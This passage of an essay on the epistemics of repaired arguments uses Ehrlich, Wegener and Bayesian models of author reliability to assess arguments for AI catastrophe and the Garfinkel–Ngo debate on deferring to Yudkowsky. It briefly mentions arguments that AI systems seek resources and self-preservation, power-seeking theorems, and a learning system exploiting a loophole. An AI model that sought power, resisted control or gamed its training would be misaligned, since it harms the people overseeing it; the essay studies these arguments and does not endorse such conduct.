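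Ehrlich's case is less helpful to a defender. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The world's population was then growing by 2.1% a year, the fastest rate ever recorded, and has since more than doubled to over eight billion. Famines killed millions of people over that period, but far fewer than he predicted. Farmers grew far more food, largely because of new varieties of wheat and rice, and birth rates fell.

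In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future. They and their defenders argued that it had helped prompt action on population and food, and that a growing population was damaging the climate, the soil and other species.

The claim that people acted in time fits badly with the original forecast, because Ehrlich had written that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths. The environmental argument is stronger, and the 1968 book did mention that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But damage to the climate over a century is a different conclusion from mass starvation within ten years, and it depends on different premises. The environmental argument is therefore closer to a replacement than a repair, in the terms used for AI risk. If it succeeds, the Ehrlichs deserve some credit for raising environmental worries early,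 but none for the famine forecast.

Ehrlich once committed himself to a testable prediction when, in 1980, he bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid. The bet was a less reliable test than its fame suggests, because later analysts calculated that he would have won in most other ten-year periods of the twentieth century. His predictions of famines that did not happen count much more heavily against him.

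Lakatos thought a person may reasonably keep working on a degenerating research programme, since it may recover, as Prout's did after a hundred years. He asked only that its supporters acknowledge its poor record, which a defender does not do by describing a failed forecast as too optimistic.

### Were Wegener's critics reasonable?

Some of Wegener's critics were scathing. *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of quotations from INCOIS, an ocean research centre in India, includes E. W. Berry's remark that such work ends in "a state of auto-intoxication", in which a person mistakes his own idea for a fact. H. F. Reid complained in 1922 that science advances by carefully comparing observations, not by guessing a cause and deducing the consequences. Others were more generous, including a palaeontologist who disputed the evidence from fossil mammals but still thought that every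 geologist should take a sympathetic interest in the hypothesis.

Fano and Macchia tried to calculate how probable drift should have seemed in the early 1930s. They started at only 5%, because the theory was so speculative. They judged that the evidence from ancient climates was nine times as likely if the continents had moved as if they had not, and gave the same figure for the fossils and for the matching rocks. The fit of the coastlines was 2.25 times as likely. On the other side, nobody had directly measured any movement, which they judged nine times as likely if the continents were fixed. American data that suited a rival model of how the crust floats were 2.25 times as likely if they were fixed. Together these figures favour drift by

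9 × 9 × 9 × 2.25 ÷ 9 ÷ 2.25 = 81.

The theory's probability therefore rises from 5% to 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift, and that it was rational at least to pursue it.

Their first conclusion is too strong. They chose these figures already knowing that continents move, and some of the figures are disputable. A geologist who found land bridges fairly plausible might have thought the fossils only 1.5 times as likely if the continents had moved. That change alone would lower the probability of continental drift to about 42%. The calculation also leaves out Jeffreys's argument that the Earth's mantle, the thick layer below the crust, was too stiff to let continents move. If a geologist thought this argument favoured fixed continents by three to one, the probability would fall further, to about 19%. These figures are all defensible, so an informed person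 could reasonably have disbelieved Wegener in 1930.

Someone whose first argument failed could still have had good reason to study the question. In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. A scientist can sensibly pursue a theory she thinks is probably false if it explains things its rivals don't and testing it would teach her a lot. Weber and Šešelja (2020) apply this distinction to Wegener's theory in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*. They hold that the objections to the theory were a problem for accepting it, but that it was still worth pursuing.

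Weber and Šešelja also borrow a finer distinction from the philosopher Hugh Lacey, between adding a claim to established knowledge, acting on it where a mistake would have consequences, and using it to guide further research. They think that only the last was appropriate for continental drift at the time. Arthur Holmes strengthened the case for research at the end of the 1920s by suggesting that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth might move the continents. He had the beginnings of a better mechanism, but too little evidence to make the theory acceptable.

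Pablo Pellegrini disagrees that scientific reasons can explain how the continental drift debate went. He had argued that such explanations overlook important issues, and in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2022), he says that Weber and Šešelja's reply ignores empirical evidence. Weber and Šešelja accept that prejudice can exist alongside good reasons, so even on their account the scientific community may have been biased.

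The critics who disbelieved Wegener in 1930 are easier to defend than those who thought the subject unworthy of attention, but disbelief became harder to defend as evidence arrived. In the mid-1960s a contributor to a published debate, *XXV. Discussion*, still maintained that the law he favoured for how rock deforms "does forbid convection and continental drift". By then magnetic measurements had shown that continents moved, which was evidence that he was applying the law wrongly.

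### The failures that people forget

In three of these four stories the conclusion survived at least in part, which makes failed arguments look more promising than they are. Suppose a thousand scientists reach conclusions by faulty arguments, and later researchers rescue twenty of those conclusions. Historians write about fifteen of the twenty, because they make good stories, and about ten of the other 980. Someone who reads only these histories will find that 60% of the conclusions were rescued, when the true figure is 2%.

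Some of the forgotten people had evidence much like Wegener's. Supporters of the expanding Earth also wanted to explain why the continents seem to fit together, and thought the planet had grown and its outer shell had split apart. Geologists abandoned the idea once they accepted plate tectonics. William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* was a bestseller in 1967, a year before Ehrlich's book, but far fewer people remember it. Anyone who defends a faulty argument by citing Wegener has chosen one of the most successful examples. We would need to know how often arguments with comparable evidence and faults turned out well.

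Omohundro's reasoning about resources and self-preservation could remain useful even if catastrophe is unlikely, just as Kempe's chains would have remained useful even if some maps had needed five colours. Yudkowsky's conclusion depended much more on the sudden jump than Wegener's did on the tides. Under Lakatos's test, the people repairing the AI risk argument could answer the charge that it is unfalsifiable by predicting something about AI systems that sceptics don't expect. Wegener's defenders can point to measurements showing that the continents move, but nobody yet knows whether the conclusion about AI is true.

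## How much should a successful repair change our view of the author's reliability?

When other people repair an author's argument, his admirers tend to say that he must have had some real insight, because his conclusion held up even though his argument didn't. His critics tend to say that he made a serious mistake and left others to find a good reason for believing him. Both groups treat the same events as evidence about his reliability. An invented example with numbers shows how strong that evidence is and why it can point either way.

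### A flaw followed by a repair

Suppose there are two kinds of author. Reliable authors reach true conclusions 60% of the time. Sensational authors prefer dramatic conclusions, and only 20% of theirs are true. Reliable authors also argue more carefully, so critics find a serious flaw in 50% of their original arguments, compared with 80% for sensational authors. Before we hear anything about an author's argument, we think he is equally likely to be either kind.

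Critics then find a flaw in his argument, and other people try to repair it. If his conclusion is true, they have an 80% chance of producing an argument that survives criticism. If it is false, they still have some chance of doing so, because critics can miss a mistake. We call this chance *f* and assume for now that it is 30%.

Imagine 1,000 authors of each kind, with one argument each. Among the reliable authors, 500 have flawed arguments. Of those arguments, 300 have true conclusions, and others successfully repair 240 of them. The remaining 200 have false conclusions, and others successfully repair 60. That makes 300 reliable authors whose flawed arguments were repaired.

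Among the sensational authors, 800 have flawed arguments. Repairers rescue 128 of the 160 true conclusions and 192 of the 640 false ones, 320 in all. Repairers also rescue the arguments of 300 reliable authors. So if all we know about an author is that critics found a flaw and somebody repaired it, the probability that he is reliable is 300/620, or about 48%. We started at 50%, so the flaw and the repair together hardly change our view of him.

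The flaw lowered the probability that the author is reliable to 500/1,300, or 38%, and the repair raised it to 48%. A failed attempt at repair would have lowered it further, to 29%. The admirers are therefore right that the repair is evidence in the author's favor, but it only offsets the evidence from the flaw.

The repair supports the conclusion much more than it supports the author's reliability. Of the 1,300 flawed arguments, 460 (35%) have true conclusions, compared with 368 (59%) of the 620 that people managed to repair. A reader could reasonably become much more confident of the conclusion and end up no more confident in the author than before the critics found the flaw.

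These results depend heavily on *f*. The general formula for the probability that the author is reliable is

0.5(0.48 + 0.4*f*) / [0.5(0.48 + 0.4*f*) + 0.8(0.16 + 0.8*f*)].

| Chance of repairing a false conclusion (*f*) | Reliable authors with a repair | Sensational authors with a repair | Probability that the author is reliable | Probability that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 160 | 61% | 90% |
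| 30% | 300 | 320 | 48% | 59% |
| 70% | 380 | 576 | 40% | 38% |

A high *f* helps sensational authors most because they have 640 false conclusions that could be repaired, while reliable authors have 200. After a repair, the author seems more reliable than he did at the start only if *f* is below about 25%. If *f* reaches 80%, people can repair false conclusions as easily as true ones, so we learn nothing from a repair. If nobody could repair a false conclusion, a repair would prove that the author was right. Even then, the probability that he is reliable would rise only to 65%, because his flawed argument would still count against him.

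The calculation makes two independence assumptions. The first is that once we know which kind of author he is, a flaw in his argument is no further evidence about whether his conclusion is true. The second is that once we know whether his conclusion is true, the chance of a repair doesn't depend on which kind of author he is or what was wrong with his argument.

Neither assumption is quite realistic. If an argument is meant to prove its conclusion and the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a flaw. Only arguments from probable evidence can be good and still lead to a false conclusion. If every false conclusion comes with a flawed argument, all 400 of the reliable authors' false conclusions come from their 500 flawed arguments, and all 800 of the sensational authors' flawed arguments have false conclusions. The three probabilities become 71%, 45% and 39%, so the author's reputation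 depends even more on *f*.

Relaxing the other assumption could help the author, because a reliable author may leave better material for a repair, as Kempe did with his chains. If people can repair 90% of reliable authors' true conclusions but only 70% of sensational authors', the 48% becomes 52%. Anyone who defends the author this way has to show that the repairers used the author's material.

### How easily could people have repaired a false conclusion?

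For the inspector's bridge, *f* is close to zero, because if the gravel had been in place, the divers would have found it and nobody could have built a convincing case on its absence. Arguments about superintelligence are much harder to check, and nobody has measured how often people repair arguments for false conclusions about it in ways that survive criticism.

The number of people who try makes a large difference. Suppose one attempt to repair a false conclusion has a 5% chance of producing an argument whose mistake nobody finds. If seven people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If 24 people try, it is about 71%. Extra attempts also raise the repair rate for true conclusions, but even if that rate reached its maximum of 100%, an *f* of 70% would leave the author at only 42%.

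Real attempts at repair are not independent, because writers read one another. Someone who has seen an earlier repair fail can avoid its mistake. This helps writers produce better arguments for true conclusions, but also more persuasive arguments for false ones. Writers may also share a blind spot, in which case another attempt adds little. At least Christiano, Grace, Carlsmith, Turner and Amodei have taken up the early authors' conclusion, and all of them had years of other people's criticism to work with. A successful repair here is therefore less surprising than one for an obscure argument that only a single stranger took up.

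Weakening the conclusion also makes an argument easier to repair. The chemists who shrank Prout's unit to a quarter of a hydrogen atom made his idea nearly impossible to refute, and a claim that AI carries some risk of catastrophe is similarly hard to refute. Many people could write a passable argument that the risk is above 1%, whether or not it is, but far fewer could write one for a risk above 90%. A repair that supports a risk of 5% may be excellent work, but it should add very little to the reputation of someone who was nearly certain of catastrophe, since people could probably have argued for 5% even if that person was badly wrong.

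Readers also need to know how many repairs failed. Three good repairs out of four attempts would be impressive, but three out of forty would be much less so, and people seldom publish an argument that failed while they were writing it. Knowing about this selection may not be enough to correct for it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people examples of successful companies and asked them to bet on a new one. Some participants saw only founders who had dropped out of college, while others saw only graduates. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely than the others to bet on a company founded by a dropout.

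AI risk research has at least one well-documented failure, the power-seeking theorems that Turner came to regret. His candour helps readers judge how hard the repair is, but not how many other people gave up quietly.

We could roughly estimate *f* by having equally able people try to repair an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose one group writes an argument that catastrophe is likely, another writes an argument that it is very unlikely, and both arguments survive years of informed criticism. At least one of the conclusions must be false, so critics in this field can't be very good at catching a bad argument. If only one side's argument survived, that would be better evidence for its conclusion and, to a smaller extent, for the reliability of the people who had reached it early. The test would be fair only if both sides put in similar effort, and so far many more people have worked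 on arguments for catastrophe than on positive arguments for safety.

### Reasons added afterwards

Yudkowsky himself warned about arguments built to support a conclusion people already hold. His *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make it more or less likely that a box has the diamond. The owner of box B outbids the other owner for the services of a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. The arguer then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest.

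Yudkowsky contrasts the clever arguer with a curious inquirer, who writes down all the signs for both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. The inquirer's number depends on the signs. The clever arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so that conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

He then applies this to a driver whose brakes squeal. If the driver doesn't want to pay for new brakes and looks for reasons to think the old ones are fine, the conclusion actually comes from a rule of never repairing anything expensive. Arguments the driver thinks of later "will not change anything either way", because they can't improve the rule that produced the conclusion.

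The same is true of a repaired argument for AI risk. Yudkowsky reached his conclusion before 2008, so the reasons Carlsmith gave in 2021 can't have made Yudkowsky's way of reaching it any better. They can still change our estimate of how good it was. In the invented example, the repair only helps us guess whether the author was reliable or sensational from the start.

The parable also applies to people who repair arguments. If they start from a conclusion and keep trying until some argument for it looks convincing, they will often succeed whether or not the conclusion is true, and *f* will be high. A study of financial analysts by Beshears and Milkman suggests that people do cling to unusual views in this way. Some analysts had made a forecast of a company's quarterly earnings that was far from the consensus and turned out to be wrong. They then adjusted their forecasts for the rest of the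 year less than analysts who had been close to the consensus, which on average made them less accurate. They don't seem to have had a financial reason to be stubborn. An author who repairs his own argument after a public failure may feel a similar pull, and so may his friends.

It is hard to tell from a finished argument whether its author wrote the conclusion first. In the comments on *The Bottom Line*, one reader asked what would count as evidence of this. Another suggested looking at the author's past accuracy, at whether he had an incentive to be biased, and at a sample of his evidence to see whether he had left out anything inconvenient. The second reader added that an author may do something in between. He might start with a tentative conclusion of, say, 65 when an unbiased look at the evidence would give 45, and then move down to 55 as he works through the argument.

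By these standards, the people who repaired the AI argument don't look much like the clever arguer. Carlsmith's employer funded research on AI risk, which gave him some reason to find the risk serious, but his estimate was far below what the most worried people believed. Turner became a critic of his own theorems. Amodei's commercial interest makes his case less clear. If most of the repairers were willing to reach a different conclusion, *f* is lower than we would guess from the number of attempts alone. But some of them did reach milder conclusions, which give little support to an author who was nearly certain.

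Yudkowsky also warned readers against using the parable to dismiss any argument they dislike. He pointed out that if the world's cleverest arguer says the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. A reader who can check an argument should do so, whatever the writer's motives. Turner's theorems, for example, are valid regardless of why he wanted to prove them. His motives would matter more in judging whether the theorems describe real AI systems, because a reader can't settle that by checking the algebra.

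### When a correct forecast is a bad sign

So far, a successful repair has always raised the probability that the author is reliable, at least from where it stood after critics found the flaw. Research on forecasting suggests that even a correct prediction can sometimes lower it. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) defined forecasting ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts, and asked what correctly predicting an extreme event tells us about a person's ability.

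As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict an extreme event, because such events are rare and the evidence for one is seldom strong enough. Forecasters who overreact to signals or trust their gut predict extreme events more often, so they also account for more of the correct predictions.

For example, suppose inflation jumps unexpectedly in 10 quarters out of 200. A careful forecaster predicts three jumps and is right about two of them. A rash forecaster predicts 80 jumps at random and is right about four on average. If we know only that one of them correctly predicted last quarter's jump, the rash forecaster is twice as likely as the careful one to have done so. But counting both false alarms and missed jumps, the rash forecaster is wrong in about 82 quarters and the careful one in only nine.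 The inspector who condemns every bridge is an extreme case of the rash forecaster, because she catches every dangerous bridge but also condemns every safe one.

Denrell and Fang derived the result from a formal model. According to the abstract of *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the result was consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that they took the survey predictions of roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

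*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes an analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but whose forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the final period after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two. He had correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and concluding that people must have money to spend.

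Keohane tells a similar story about Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned in 2006 of a housing crash and a severe recession, and became famous when both happened. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year at almost $80. That March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600, but it ended the year above 1,115. Keohane chose these examples to make a point, so they don't measure Roubini's overall accuracy, but they do show that a forecaster can have one spectacular success and soon afterwards make serious errors on related questions.

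If AI did cause a catastrophe, Yudkowsky's prediction would be one of the most extreme forecasts ever to come true, but even that wouldn't show that his judgement was good in general. A successful repair of his argument shows less, because it leaves open whether the forecast will come true.

But the study has important limits here. It covered three years and a few dozen people, and its most striking comparison concerns a single analyst. Its extreme outcomes were also fairly ordinary. If economists expected 2% inflation on average, 2.4% would count as extreme. Nothing in the data resembles a forecast of human extinction, and nobody knows whether people who make bold claims about next year's inflation reason like people who spend decades on one question about the distant future.

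The economists may also have had reasons to sound bolder than they were. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which used the same newspaper's panel, notes research suggesting that forecasters may have incentives to make more extreme predictions than they would if they cared only about accuracy. An economist who makes an unusual forecast and turns out to be right gets attention. Denrell says he chose these data because the forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but they could still have had an incentive to stand out. If some economists exaggerated on purpose, their bad records are evidence of showmanship more than of poor judgement.

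Skill may matter less in economic forecasting than elsewhere. The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All* (2007) found that economists struggled to beat the median prediction consistently over a longer period, starting in 1983. If hardly anyone in a field has much skill, an outstanding result is probably luck. Denrell contrasts trading stocks with the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck. So before we apply his finding to AI risk, we need to know whether forecasting AI is more like sprinting or trading, and that is part of what people disagree about.

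Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful some people are. A smoke alarm that goes off every time somebody makes toast is usually wrong, but a family might sensibly keep it if it never misses a fire. Someone who predicts disasters too readily might similarly draw attention to dangers that others ignore.

Fame can also make it harder to judge skill. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that when success breeds further success, the highest performers are not the ones with the greatest expected skill. The top performers' results mostly reflect how strongly early luck compounded. Something similar could happen with a well-known argument. A famous author attracts readers, some of whom repair his argument, and each repair makes him more famous. His argument is therefore more likely to end up with a good repair than an equally promising one by an unknown author.

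### Could the author have had good intuition?

Admirers can also reply to the critics that the author's judgement was good all along and he merely explained it badly. On this view, his published argument was an attempt to put into words something he had noticed, and the repair is a better attempt. This does happen, and psychologists have studied when to expect it.

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in human judgement and Gary Klein studied experts whose snap decisions were remarkably good, but when they set out to argue with each other, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range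 of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had tried to justify her judgement from a textbook might have given a bad argument for a correct diagnosis.

Kahneman had a very different experience in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing each of them, he felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when he made them.

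Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and they have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses met both conditions, because sick babies show early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether a baby was sick. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and when the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts at it, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

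Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then moved to the next bed without washing his hands. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

The bridge inspector who saw the sag meets both conditions. Decks sag for reasons that engineers understand, and after each inspection somebody opens the casings or sends down divers, so she finds out whether she was right. If she had told the county that the bridge felt wrong but given a poor reason, closing the road to look would still have been sensible.

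An author who predicts that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity can't have had that kind of practice, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. There may be reliable cues to which ones would turn out badly, but nobody has had the chance to learn them from experience. Kahneman and Klein say that without such opportunities, a valid intuition "can only be due to a lucky accident or to magic".

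The author's confidence doesn't help us judge their reliability either. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones by how sure they feel, because certainty often comes from how neatly the evidence fits together, even when there is little of it and it is weak. The early case for AI risk fits together neatly, with each premise supporting the others, so we should expect people who know it well to feel sure of it whether or not it is right.

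The intuition defence is stronger for narrower claims. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when someone is skilled at some parts of a job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Someone who had trained hundreds of learning systems and seen many of them find loopholes, like the cyclist that rode in circles, could have developed a justified sense that the next one would too. Their intuition about whether a training method would go wrong might deserve trust even if their explanation was muddled. That trust would not extend to their intuition about what happens after an AI becomes more capable than everyone put together, just as an experienced firefighter's instincts may fail in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage.

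It is hard to find evidence that Yudkowsky had even the narrower kind of practice when he wrote his draft in 2006. His best example of training gone wrong was the possibly apocryphal story of the tanks. He may have had other experience that he didn't mention, but a defender can't assume he did, because the defender is trying to show that Yudkowsky's intuition was good.

Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas he reasoned his way to his conclusion. People can reason correctly about things nobody has experienced. Engineers worked out how to land on the moon before anyone had done it, because their calculations were sound and other people could check them. But we have to judge Yudkowsky's reasoning by the argument he published, and the flaws in it count against him. His defenders could instead say that his intuition was better than his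 argument, but trusting that intuition would require practice and feedback that nobody could have had.

The invented example already allows for authors with good intuition and poor explanations. In it, a reliable author has a flawed argument half the time and still reaches a true conclusion 60% of the time. So an admirer who points to good intuition is describing what a reliable author might be like, without giving further evidence that this author is reliable.

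Kahneman and Klein's conditions do affect the probability we should start with. If hardly anyone could have learned to make good judgements about superintelligence, reliable authors on this subject should be rare, and even odds are too high. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the author is reliable. After a flaw and a repair, the probability is about 9% if *f* is 30%, and 15% if *f* is 5%.

Someone who still believes in the author's intuition could try what the researchers did with the nurses. They asked about specific cases, identified the signs the nurses were responding to, and confirmed those signs with nurses at a different hospital. An author of an AI risk argument could say which features of a system make him expect trouble, apply them to systems he hasn't seen, and let other people check the results. If other people could use those features to predict which systems will misbehave,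 we would have good reason to think he had noticed something real, even if he first explained it badly.

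## Should people defer to authors who were early and partly right?

Few people have time to test an author's intuition like this or to check every step of an argument about AI, so they have to decide whose opinion to trust. Yudkowsky is an obvious choice, because he was early and has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky himself often warns against deferring too much.

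### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

Garfinkel listed several of Yudkowsky's past beliefs that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

| Period | What Yudkowsky believed | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology will probably arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own small team will build an AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
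| 2008 | A small team with little computing power will probably set off a sudden jump in AI | Not settled, but progress so far has taken huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The existing arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Disputed; Garfinkel found important gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Coherence theorems strongly support the case for AI risk | Disputed; Garfinkel later doubted whether to include this example |

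In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, thought it virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse nanotechnology, and he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build such an AI. The institute also worked on a new programming language, Flare, and told readers it expected to use Flare to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language.

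By the time of his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was imagining a team that has a few deep insights, works in a basement for a while and produces an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data, and asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, but he suggested a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before then. Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons much too weak for such an extreme forecast. One was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replied that even if a fairly short program could match a human mind, developers might still need enormous computing power to create it.

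Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many readers already admired Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes. A critic could list five failures even for someone who got 45 of 50 notable predictions right. So Garfinkel's examples refute the idea that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong about technology, but they can't show how often he is wrong. Muehlhauser's AI grader at least covered whole texts, though nobody had checked its verdicts.

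Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast deserves more weight than the others because it closely resembles his later forecast about AI. In both cases he was highly confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and the date for nanotechnology has passed. But it is a single forecast, and he was very young when he made it.

After a long discussion beneath the post, Garfinkel conceded that he had under-supported his main claim, because he had described Yudkowsky's mistakes without properly weighing them against the reasons for trusting him. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He picked the examples that came to mind first, then realised that he couldn't show they were representative. He said he would have added caveats to the example about coherence theorems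 or dropped it, because commenters had pointed out a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's meaning.

Garfinkel kept the nanotechnology example, which one commenter had likened to a silly high school essay. He answered that very few people of that age start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief. He still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

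### A mixed record as "the price of entry"

Ngo disliked both the post's conclusion and its method. He thought most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, should give Yudkowsky's views much more weight than they did. He argued that people who break new ground will get many things wrong, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry". He added that most researchers with cleaner records had never made a big claim, largely because they hadn't been able to come up with the early insights.

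He also argued that a very small number of people produce most of the important new ideas. Hindsight hides this, because once somebody has explained an idea, it is hard to imagine how many foolish things the rest of us would have said instead. Judging people by their mistakes rewards those who say little and those who adjust their opinions towards everyone else's before they speak, whereas Yudkowsky may just report where his own reasoning leads. If people then defer to the cautious ones, who have already deferred to others, original thinkers end up with almost no influence.

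Ngo is right that we should expect a pioneer to make more mistakes. That doesn't excuse the pioneer's confidence, though, because nobody has to be sure of an idea to propose it. Yudkowsky could have told readers in 2001 that his team had a small chance of building a superhuman AI and that the attempt was worthwhile anyway. Ngo also thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

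His other main piece of evidence was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he found more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. How strongly this supports Yudkowsky depends on why people moved. If a hundred people each checked the arguments and were persuaded, that is a hundred partly independent judgements in his favour, but if ninety of them moved because they admired him, it is closer to ten. Garfinkel thought deference to Yudkowsky had significantly influenced many people's views. If he was right, counting their agreement as a further reason to defer would partly count Yudkowsky's opinion twice.

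Garfinkel defended his distinction between innovative thinking and accurate probabilities by pointing out that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. His examples were the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality.

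Garfinkel thought that, other things being equal, people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, partly because they have had longer to think. But he also gave reasons to trust them less. They may be attached to their theory and want it to be as important as possible. They may have been early because they believed it before the evidence justified it, just as the economic forecasters who correctly predict an extreme event are often rash. And they have had less chance to show that they can change their minds. He contrasted them with Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

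Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's influence had probably been very good for the world, but was irrelevant to how much anyone should trust Yudkowsky's estimates. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything he did but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm had given his real-life readers the same ideas. Yudkowsky's judgement would then have been just as good, even though he would have influenced nobody.

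### Taking an idea seriously and believing it

Ngo's strongest point was that deference helps us decide which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many for anyone to examine them all.

An idea can be worth examining even if it is probably false. Suppose a foundation can have a claim investigated for $1 million, and would do $1 billion worth of good by acting on it if it were true. The investigation is worth paying for if the claim has more than a 0.1% chance of being true. Claims from a thinker who is wrong nine times out of ten easily meet that standard, and it hardly matters whether he says he is 50% or 99% sure of them.

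Garfinkel thought that by 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. This is even more true in 2026, when the head of a leading AI company publishes long essays about the danger. Yudkowsky's support was most useful when hardly anyone else was raising the subject. It may still help his newer or less familiar ideas, but it no longer helps the general idea that AI could be catastrophic.

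Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that people who have to make decisions can't avoid the probabilities. Suppose a foundation is choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing such a pandemic saves the future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it does so in half of cases. Borrowing the higher figure makes pandemic work look 5,000 times less valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand and took another commenter's doubts as a reason to revise it. But even 99% would make the work look 50 times less valuable.

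Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one of Yudkowsky's estimates without the related ones. As far as Ngo could tell, Yudkowsky also thought that money spent on AI safety was very unlikely to help. A foundation that accepted both views would consider pandemic work and AI work nearly hopeless, so it would have no clear reason to move money from one to the other.

He also thought that people could correct for overconfidence. Take an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely to be right and everyone else thinks are 10% likely. Ngo suggested halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it a weight of about 30%:

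0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would if the foundation ignored Yudkowsky, which Ngo considered a small difference in such an uncertain field. Shah called this a crazy way to compare projects. If a project's most enthusiastic supporter is 90% sure of it and a critic gives it 10%, their estimates differ by only a factor of nine. But people also disagree about how much good a project would do if it worked, and those disagreements can be thousands of times larger.

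### Deferring to advice

The argument with Shah led Ngo to write a fuller account of deference. He proposed that when we can't combine two people's worldviews, we should ask each person what to do and combine their advice rather than average their probabilities.

One of his examples shows how averaging can go wrong. You are deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks you will probably get in but would hate it, and the other thinks you would love it but will almost certainly be rejected. Let's say the first gives you a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy if you go, and the second gives you 10% and 90%. Both therefore think you have a 9% chance of ending up there and happy. If you average their answers to each question, you get 50% and 50%, which makes 25%, so applying looks like a fairly good bet even though both advisers think it is a poor one.

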